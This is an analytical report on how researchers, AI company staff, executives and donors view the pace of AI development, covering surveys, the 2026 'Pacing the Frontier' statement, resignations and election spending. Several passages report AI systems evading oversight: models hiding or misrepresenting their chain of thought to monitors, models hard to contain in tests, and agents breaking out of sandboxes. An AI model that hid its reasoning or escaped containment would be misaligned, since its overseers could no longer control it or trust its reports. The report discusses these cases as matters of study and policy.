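Fewer respondents are accelerationists than favour speed. A person who wants AI developed as quickly as possible may still accept safety rules that slow it down somewhat, which an accelerationist would oppose. "AI" is also a broad term. When the London team asked where governments should spend more on AI research, respondents clearly preferred healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military uses. Some of the 29% who agreed may have been thinking of medical uses such as cancer scans.

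### The people who did not reply

The margin of error for the London survey's 29% would be about 1.4 percentage points either way. That margin allows for chance variation in sampling, but it assumes that the people who replied were like the people who didn't, and more than 95% of those invited are missing from the results.

Without that assumption the survey fixes very little. About 1,235 people in the analysis agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. If nobody else on the invitation list agreed, they were 1.2% of the 99,516. If everybody else did, the share was 97%. The true figure is a weighted average:

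True share = (0.043 × 29%) + (0.957 × the share among everyone else)

Almost all the weight falls on the second term, and the survey contains no direct information about it.

Neither extreme is believable. A more useful way to test the 29% is to ask how much the two sides would have to differ in their willingness to fill in a questionnaire for the figure to be misleading.

| Chance that a supporter of maximum speed replied, compared with anyone else | True share who support maximum speed |
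|---|---|
| Three times as high | 12% |
| Twice as high | 17% |
| The same | 29% |
| Half as high | 45% |
| A third as high | 55% |

For supporters of maximum speed to be a majority of the people invited, everyone else would have to have been about two and a half times as likely to reply. Because so few people replied, that would take a difference of only a few percentage points, with 2.5% of the supporters and 6.1% of the others ending up in the analysis. People who are impatient to build AI might well delete a university's email about AI's social effects, but so might people with little interest in the future of AI, who needn't be in favour of speed at all.

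AI Impacts' result is even more fragile because its two sides were so close. If researchers who wanted faster progress were only 11% more likely to take part than those who wanted slower progress, the two groups would be equal in size among everyone invited. The lead for "faster" is therefore too small to be reliable evidence that more researchers wanted faster progress than slower. The survey is much better evidence that AI researchers were divided in 2023, since a profession that largely agreed would look evenly split only if the minority had been far more likely to respond.

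O'Donovan and colleagues write that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Grace and colleagues compared the response rates of different groups and found that most were similar. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the group's lead researcher, Katja Grace, adds that the invitations were vague about the subject, which makes it harder for people to join or stay away because of their views on extinction. These are good precautions, but they can't show whether people who didn't reply think differently about the speed of AI, because researchers can look up where those people work or how often others cite their papers, but not their opinions.

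At least one researcher is known to have declined AI Impacts' survey because of his opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and chose not to take part because he thought too many of them assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. If many others did the same, the survey is missing some of the researchers least worried about AI and may exaggerate the demand for slower progress.

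### Most of the respondents are academics

In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% worked in industry, government or the public sector. The people who decide how fast frontier AI is developed work at a handful of companies, so a survey like this one mostly records the views of people outside those companies.

The size of that distortion in the 29% figure depends on how much the two groups disagree. If support for maximum speed were 20 points higher outside universities, about 24% of academics and 44% of the others would have agreed. A survey split evenly between the two groups would then have found 34% support, up from 29% but still far from a majority.

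The evidence on whether industry and university researchers disagree is mixed. Industry researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, but they were also somewhat more worried about jobs and hype. Similar shares of industry researchers (43%) and academics (47%) said that AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work, an issue on which one might expect a sharp conflict of interest.

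Academics may also approach the subject differently. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, they grew wary of predictions after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a reputation for overpromising, and they remain a bit more cautious about speculation than others. A professor who refuses to speculate about superintelligence has less reason either to fear it or to hurry towards it, which might help explain why so many respondents in London's survey took neither side on speed. This difference also means that academics' answers can't stand in for those of company staff, 1,386 of whom have now signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

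### The quarrel over asking about extinction

The two research teams disagree about what surveys of AI researchers are for. AI Impacts asks for forecasts, including the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, between 38% and 51% of its respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The London team asked people to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI, and about 3% of the 3,718 answers were about existential risk.

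O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts' framing undermines the value of its findings. They say it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides their uncertainty by making them express it as a number. They also object that the questions leave little room for other ways of thinking about risk, and they describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the London team's own account for a wider audience, explains that the team valued experts' answers as evidence of present concerns, not as predictions. In Scientific American, Dietterich said that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat, and other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from sources connected with effective altruism.

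AI Impacts agrees with part of this criticism. Grace and colleagues write that AI researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. They defend the predictions as one piece of evidence among several, from people who know the technology well. They also gave randomly chosen groups different versions of many questions to show how much the wording mattered. Grace replied to the critics that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that there ought to be at least one survey on the question.

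The tests of wording partly support the critics. When respondents named the year by which human-level AI would have a given chance of arriving, their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. When others gave the chance of its arriving by a given year, their answers put it 34 years away. The gap was even larger between two descriptions of almost the same event, with respondents expecting machines to be able to do every task about 70 years before they could do every job. Answers that vary this much with wording are rough impressions, but AI Impacts ran and published the tests that show how rough they are.

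The London team's 3% has a weakness too, because the team asked people what worried them most, while many readers will want to know whether they take the risk of extinction seriously. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still write "misinformation", because misinformation is already here. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since it counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One answer could fall under several headings, so these figures can't simply be added up, but the share of people with at least one of these worries, including extinction, is between 4% and 12%.

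The probabilities people assign to risks matter more for the question of pace than their greatest worries, because someone can favour a slowdown over a 5% risk they rarely think about. In the London survey, only 1.6% of people named the speed of AI as their greatest worry, and 1.0% were most worried that progress would slow down or stall. Yet about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, so this opposition was common among people who mainly worried about other things.

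More respondents to the London questionnaire opposed developing AI at maximum speed than supported it, even though the questionnaire focused on everyday harms such as fraud, privacy violations and job losses. This suggests that researchers' support for caution doesn't depend on a survey having just asked them about extinction.

### The American public

Americans are more united than researchers were in 2023 and 2024. In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% said that AI was developing too fast or that it should slow down. In one of them, conducted in October by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development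 but not stop it, a difference that is lost when surveys combine the two answers. The dates may explain some of the gap between the public and researchers, since most of the surveys of researchers are older than the events that alarmed people in 2026. But the London team found a similar gap earlier, when it compared its results with a British government survey from 2023. Only 9% of AI researchers thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. The two groups mostly agreed about the harms, and both ranked disinformation, misuse of personal data and cybercrime highest. They disagreed much more about the benefits, as 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

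## What do people inside the leading AI companies say about the pace?

Most respondents to the surveys of AI researchers were academics. Employees of the frontier companies have expressed their views in other ways, including open letters, essays, resignations and anonymous conversations with journalists. The largest of these efforts is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that soon had 1,171 signatures from company staff.

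### What the signers asked for

The signers' one request was for the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They explained that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

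The signers did not ask any company to slow down now, propose a speed limit, specify the tools or say when anyone should use them. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) nevertheless reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

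Because the request was so modest, people who disagree about speed could all sign it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post on the blog thezvi, collected comments from signers at OpenAI:

- Leo Gao, a researcher, wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to slow down.
- Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.
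- Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.
- An employee who posts as viemccoy wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" and promised accelerationist followers to fight against a permanent pause.

Some people who want AI development to stop found the text too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone's life, accused the signers of "softpedaling" and wanted them to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's wording but thought the statement would have lost many signatures if it had included the word "stop".

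### Who signed

Dario Amodei is the only chief executive of a large frontier company among the twenty signers the website lists first. The others include Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, had signed by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

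OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. So employees at those two companies risked little by signing, and their signatures are weaker evidence of strong feeling than a public protest would be.

On the evening the statement appeared, Andrew Trask searched the website for each company's name and divided its number of signers by its headcount on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results.

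| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are approximate because LinkedIn profiles may be out of date and a search for "Google" also finds signers who work outside DeepMind. But even a large error would leave the signers in a small minority. If Anthropic had a fifth fewer employees than LinkedIn shows, its share would rise only to 12%. If all 1,386 people who have now signed worked at these three companies, they would make up 5.3% of the staff.

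Anthropic's employees signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google's. Only roughly 40 to 80 signatures came from outside these three companies, depending on when they were counted, so Meta had few signers despite its chief scientist's support. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Microsoft employees had signed by 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026).

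The remaining 96% are not necessarily accelerationists. Many sell software, recruit staff or write contracts, and may never have considered how fast AI research should go. If 30% of Anthropic's employees do technical work and all its signers came from that group, about a third of its technical staff signed. Mowshowitz says the campaign also seems to have focused on senior staff, and a much larger share of the best-known people signed.

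Some people signed late. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the first-day total, and Willison found 1,324 signatures five days later. Counting every employee who had not signed by 28 July as an opponent would have been wrong for at least 190 people. Others may have agreed with Soares that the request was too weak, or may not have trusted the US government to run such an effort. Fear of the boss is a poor explanation at Anthropic, where more than 90% of employees had not signed even though the chief executive had.

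Employees can also sign in far larger numbers when they care enough. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post said the letter worked because it put pressure on management. It also concerned the signers' own jobs and shares, so it's no surprise that a much smaller proportion of employees signed a request to the government.

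### Earlier letters asked for more

Three well-known public statements raised the alarm about advanced AI before 2026. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, said in a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

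| Statement | Demand | Company leaders and staff who signed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful models for six months | Elon Musk and some DeepMind researchers, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind |
| May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | The heads of all three companies, with senior colleagues such as Sutskever |
| October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | None of the three heads |
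| July 2026 | Prepare tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,171 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |

The 2023 pause letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and the 2025 statement more than 100,000, but most signers were outside the frontier companies, which then had far fewer employees than that. Only the 2026 statement was limited to company staff, so comparing the totals is a poor way to judge how opinion inside the companies changed.

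Company leaders signed statements that would not oblige them to change course immediately, but few signed those that would. Many more employees signed the 2026 text, perhaps because they had become more frightened, because its demands were weaker, or both.

A signature also doesn't reliably predict what the signer will do. Musk signed the call for a six-month pause in the same month that he incorporated xAI, which went on to build frontier models. He may have wanted everyone to stop and entered the race because they wouldn't, or he may have wanted time to catch up.

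### What researchers feared in 2025

Some company researchers had described their fears at length a year earlier, in confidential interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left them, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

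Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner, from cyberattacks to engineered diseases. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six worried that the first company or country to automate research would gain a lead nobody could overcome, and six worried that researchers like themselves would become irrelevant. Only three mentioned the pressure on companies to put profit before safety.

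Company researchers and academics differed mainly in how seriously they took the scenario. All participants at frontier companies had thought about it, and they reported discussing it regularly at work with their leaders' encouragement. Most saw a fairly clear path from AI that writes code to AI that does research. Academics more often expected major obstacles. Field and colleagues quote one who feared "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot" for raising the subject.

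Participants offered two explanations for the difference. The first is that company researchers had watched one predicted obstacle after another disappear and had seen results that outsiders had not. The second is that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which have a commercial reason to encourage that belief. Both could be true, and the interviews can't separate their effects.

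Of the 20 participants with a clear opinion on whether companies would release AI that can speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep it for themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Those who expected secrecy pointed out that a release would help competitors. They also thought that scarce chips might be more valuable for research than for answering customers' questions. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do as much work as researchers paid $1 million.

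Some people at the companies did not favour firm limits. One researcher at a frontier company warned that a ban on crossing a fixed threshold might stop useful progress and look "pretty silly" later. Another called checking compliance with such rules "a nightmare". Several participants preferred that companies report how much of their research was done by AI, so that governments could respond as events unfolded.

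The study is better at explaining researchers' reasoning than at measuring how common each opinion is. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and others had written papers on self-improving AI, so the sample included few people who had not thought much about the subject. It also included only seven current company researchers, far too few to represent thousands. But the interviews show that some people at the frontier companies took the danger seriously in private nearly a year before the 2026 petition and the security incidents that preceded it.

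### A chief scientist's case for continuing

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki recalls staying at OpenAI's office one night in mid-2023 with a colleague after they saw early results from reasoning models. He says they thought less about products than about the "sobering fact" that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. Three years later, he strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He calls for "extreme caution" and doubts that anyone is prepared.

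Pachocki's greatest technical worry is that OpenAI is losing its main way of checking on its models. OpenAI reads each model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out while reasoning, for signs of bad intentions. It tries not to reward or punish models for what they write there, because that could teach them to hide their plans. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. He also points to models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning and to solve harder problems without writing anything down.

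Pachocki nevertheless argues for continuing. Besides his argument that defenders will need smarter models, he points out that advances in safety have often depended on advances in capability. For example, researchers could not monitor chains of thought until they built models that reason in words. He also hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment, and OpenAI's first priority is to build one.

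The defence argument for continuing AI development is strongest when attackers will get better AI whatever OpenAI does. If all the leading companies slowed down together, many attackers would wait longer for stronger models, and defenders would have more time to repair software with existing ones. Defence would remain a good reason to continue only if someone outside the agreement could keep advancing.

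The link between safety and capability is a reason to build better models, but not to build them as fast as possible. Researchers could train a more capable model, then spend a year studying how to control it before training the next. Pachocki accepts much of this. He wants scaling to go only as far as confidence in safety allows, expects voluntary slowdowns to become common and calls racing forward at all costs "absurd".

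Pachocki's essay is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's research priorities. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research. In a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz says he would prefer AI that is better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself, and he blames competition for pushing companies the other way. Pachocki would presumably reply that an automated researcher can also work on alignment. Whether that makes AI safer depends on how much of the automated work goes to alignment and how much to making the next model stronger.

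### Coxon resigns, and Hubinger agrees with him

Two days after Pachocki's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Others had left AI companies with warnings before, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) covered a group of departures and public warnings in February 2026. But Coxon's post reached a far larger audience than most such warnings, with more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

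Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and criticised the two companies for different failings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

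Coxon describes Anthropic as racing reluctantly, which fits with its employees having signed the petition at three times the rate of OpenAI's. If he is right about both companies, greater concern among employees doesn't necessarily slow a company down. It may even give employees a reason to hurry, since the more dangerous they think the technology is, the more they care who builds it first.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, writing that "Jacob is correct here". Axios quotes his personal estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were more concerned. He said the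 companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Coxon left without his shares, so the charge of hype hardly fits him. The charge is harder to dismiss for Hubinger and Marks, who kept their jobs, but people trying to promote their employer would be unlikely to admit that it has no plan for its most important safety problem. Their statements are good evidence that some of the people responsible for safety at Anthropic believe the danger is grave, but they don't show that those people are right. A chance of "more than 10%" is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

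Hubinger's reasoning for staying at Anthropic is the same as a company's for continuing to race. If he left, Anthropic would probably carry on with one fewer person working on alignment. Coxon wanted his former colleagues to reject that reasoning, and asked whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. One researcher's departure may change very little, but the company would have to respond if several hundred threatened to leave together.

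### Doubts about models the public has not seen

After OpenAI's agents broke out in the summer, a source told Axios that the incident had changed how people at AI labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

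The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the start of one model's training to improve security.

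Two dozen sources can establish that this debate was happening, but not how many employees were on each side. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 16,000 employees on LinkedIn, and some of the people Mills interviewed worked elsewhere. Anonymous sources also choose whether to talk to a journalist, and the most alarmed have the strongest reason to. But anonymity lets people criticise their employers without seeking attention or risking their jobs, and Mills found support for stopping altogether, which goes well beyond the petition.

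An employee who opposes releasing a model does not necessarily want slower progress. Some of the people Mills interviewed discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but it could also speed up research, because chips that don't serve customers can run experiments, as participants told Field and colleagues in 2025. A company could then advance faster while outsiders saw less of what it was doing. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

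### Who can afford to speak

The employees who speak most freely are often the ones their companies would find hardest to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a "small cadre" of elite researchers, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, who criticise company strategy online. Employees told Curi that they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. These researchers may therefore have an influence on company decisions far out of proportion to their number, but a junior engineer who depends on a work visa might hold the same views and keep quiet.

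In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. The three dispute this, and the Associated Press reported that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising concerns. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw the dismissals as punishment would have become more careful, so less public criticism afterward would not prove that employees were less worried.

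Resignations also distort the picture by changing who remains. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is moving too fast. If a quarter of the worried employees and a tenth of the others leave each year, and the company hires nobody, the worried share falls from 20% to about 13% in three years. New recruits could raise it, but people who strongly object to building frontier AI rarely apply. A confidential staff poll in the third year would find more support for the company's pace than one in the first, even if nobody had changed their mind.

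## How common are accelerationist views among technology executives and investors?

Executives and investors have far more power over the pace of AI than the employees who sign petitions or resign, but there is less evidence about their views. Pollsters have asked chief executives whether AI could destroy humanity, technology founders what they think of regulation, and business leaders how they plan to use AI. These surveys did not include a question about whether AI development should go faster or slower, so they can't be used to estimate what share of technology leaders are accelerationists.

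### Surveys of executives and founders

In June 2023, 119 chief executives answered a survey at a virtual summit held by the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reports that about 50 of them, or 42%, said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. According to Dubai Eye's *Top CEOs fear AI could pose a threat to humanity*, 34% chose ten years, which leaves 8% for five years, and 58% were unconcerned.

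Something can have the "potential" to destroy humanity whether the chance is one in a million or one in two. Chief executives who see that potential could still want faster development to stay ahead of a hostile country, and concern for jobs could lead others to want a slowdown even if they dismiss it. The respondents also came from across business, including Walmart and Coca-Cola, as the news site OODA Loop notes, so the poll provides little evidence about technology companies in particular.

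The best study of technology founders' politics is older still. In February 2017, three researchers surveyed more than 600 founders sampled from Crunchbase, a database of startups. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the founders were more liberal than all but the most committed progressives on taxes, trade and social issues, but more conservative than most Republicans on regulation. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) argue in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* that leaders of the same industry hold distinctive political views partly because they share underlying attitudes.

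If founders still think this way, many are probably suspicious of AI regulation by default. But a founder who objects to regulating taxi apps might welcome regulation of a technology that could kill people. The founders who answered in 2017 also did not have today's AI in mind.

Recent surveys of chief executives use "accelerate" to mean faster adoption of AI, not faster development of frontier models. EY-Parthenon's *How do CEOs reimagine enterprises for a future that keeps rewriting itself?* (2026), for example, describes executives who want to speed up adoption at their own companies. They could do that with existing models, and slower frontier development might even help them. *阿莫迪的响指* (锦缎, 2026), a Chinese business commentary, argues that slower releases would give companies that build products on AI models steadier expectations.

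### Wanting speed and doubting the danger

In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) described the positions of eight prominent executives. Seven of them appear below, along with Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun. LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs a startup, AMI Labs.

| Leader | Position on pace | View of the danger |
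|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz | Any slowdown will cost lives (2023) | Treats "existential risk" as a label for hostility to technology |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "Run as fast as you can" (September 2026) | Companies can have both speed and safety |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Rejects pacing (October 2026) | An AI takeover is science fiction |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should set its own safe pace (September 2026) | Companies already have reasons to be careful |
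| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes pacing, but not if a few companies control it (September 2026) | AI outside human control isn't worth building |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supports Amodei's direction, with details to settle (September 2026) | This is a "critical moment" |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" (September 2026) | AGI is a greater risk than nuclear weapons |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress should be slower than it could be (September 2026) | The public is right to be afraid |
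| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposes a legal speed limit (by December 2026) | A stronger swarm of AI agents could cause a catastrophe |

Andreessen and Huang come closest to the definition of an accelerationist. Andreessen's manifesto is three years old, but his political donations and his firm's January 2026 repost of a conversation about the manifesto suggest that he hasn't changed his mind.

In September 2026, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Shultz's *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (2026). He also says that the industry needs no new laws. But at the conference where he urged companies to run, he advised them to hold products back until they knew the products were safe, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). That advice doesn't limit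 what companies train or use internally, and Nvidia earns money when they buy more chips for training.

LeCun opposes a slowdown mainly because he thinks the danger is imaginary. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the summer's runaway agents did what people had asked of them, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". On 12 October, he said in Seoul that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that AI will advance gradually across many fields rather than suddenly become superhuman. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also reports his claim that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place.

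Evidence could change LeCun's position, unlike that of someone who wants speed whatever the risks. If AI agents kept escaping from well-designed sandboxes, he would lose much of his case against pacing. His comparison with jets also fits poorly with opposition to regulation, because aviation authorities must approve a new airliner before it carries passengers. He says that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, but he makes an exception for mathematics and software, which are two of the skills AI would need most to improve itself.

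Other sceptics about extinction are even further from accelerationism. Slashdot's roundup includes Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market, who argues that language models aren't AGI, so there is nothing meaningful to slow down, and suspects AI companies of using warnings to promote their share sales. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, thinks the companies talk about extinction to avoid discussing real harms such as autonomous weapons. Neither argues in the roundup for building AI as fast as possible.

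Zuckerberg objects to coordination between companies. He says each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and legal liability already pushes it to do so. If he is right, companies that slow down when necessary won't lose much. Altman and Amodei disagree about the incentives, because they think competition makes it hard for a company to take enough care on its own. So Zuckerberg could want the same amount of testing as they do and still oppose their proposals.

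The leaders who favour pacing want different things. Altman expects AI progress to remain rapid, though he says "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Hassabis said that "the details need working through" and has proposed an industry-funded standards body. Nadella wants universities and many countries involved so that a handful of companies don't end up in charge. Amodei has gone furthest, and his second essay on pacing, discussed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes a speed limit among its principles for legislation, to prevent fully recursive self-improvement.

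### Two executives whose positions moved

Amodei opposed the 2023 call for a six-month pause and still thinks he was right. As 锦缎 recounts, he says the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling advanced AI, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On 12 September 2026, he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that companies needed to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. He changed his mind about how much a slowdown would achieve, but the essay, which Gibson (2026) reprints in full in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, gives no sign that he now cares less about AI's benefits.

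Musk is harder to classify. He signed the pause letter in March 2023. In September 2026, he dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction as a "psy op" (psychological operation), according to 锦缎. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reported that a few days later, on 12 September, he answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". He then said he had been sounding the alarm for years. Musk may have shared the researcher's fear but distrusted the researcher's motives, in which case his view of the danger didn't change. But someone counting accelerationists from a single post by each person could have put him on either side.

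Five of Huamani's eight executives supported some form of pacing, while Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of developing AI safely but criticised Anthropic for treating its models too much like people. Because these are executives whose opinions make news, the count can't be used to estimate the views of the thousands of others who run or finance technology companies. It does show that accelerationism is not the standard public view among leaders of the frontier companies. Far fewer venture capitalists have taken a prominent position, and the loudest are at one firm.

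### What donors bought in the 2026 elections

Political donations are another source of evidence. Much of the AI industry's money has gone through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it sees as holding the industry back. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

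According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, four people supplied 99% of the $75.5 million that the main committee had raised by 31 March 2026. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million.

The wider network probably has more supporters than that figure suggests, because it includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. The whole network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), which lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway among the donors.

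A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm and lists separate political committees funded by Meta. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

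The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI regulation bill and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

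In November, Darline Graham, the Republican who was Leading the Future's largest bet in a competitive race, lost South Carolina's Senate election. Her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts twelve competitive races involving crypto or AI money that were called by the next morning. The side the industries backed lost nine of them. Public First won in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican who lost his seat, and lost in Alabama.

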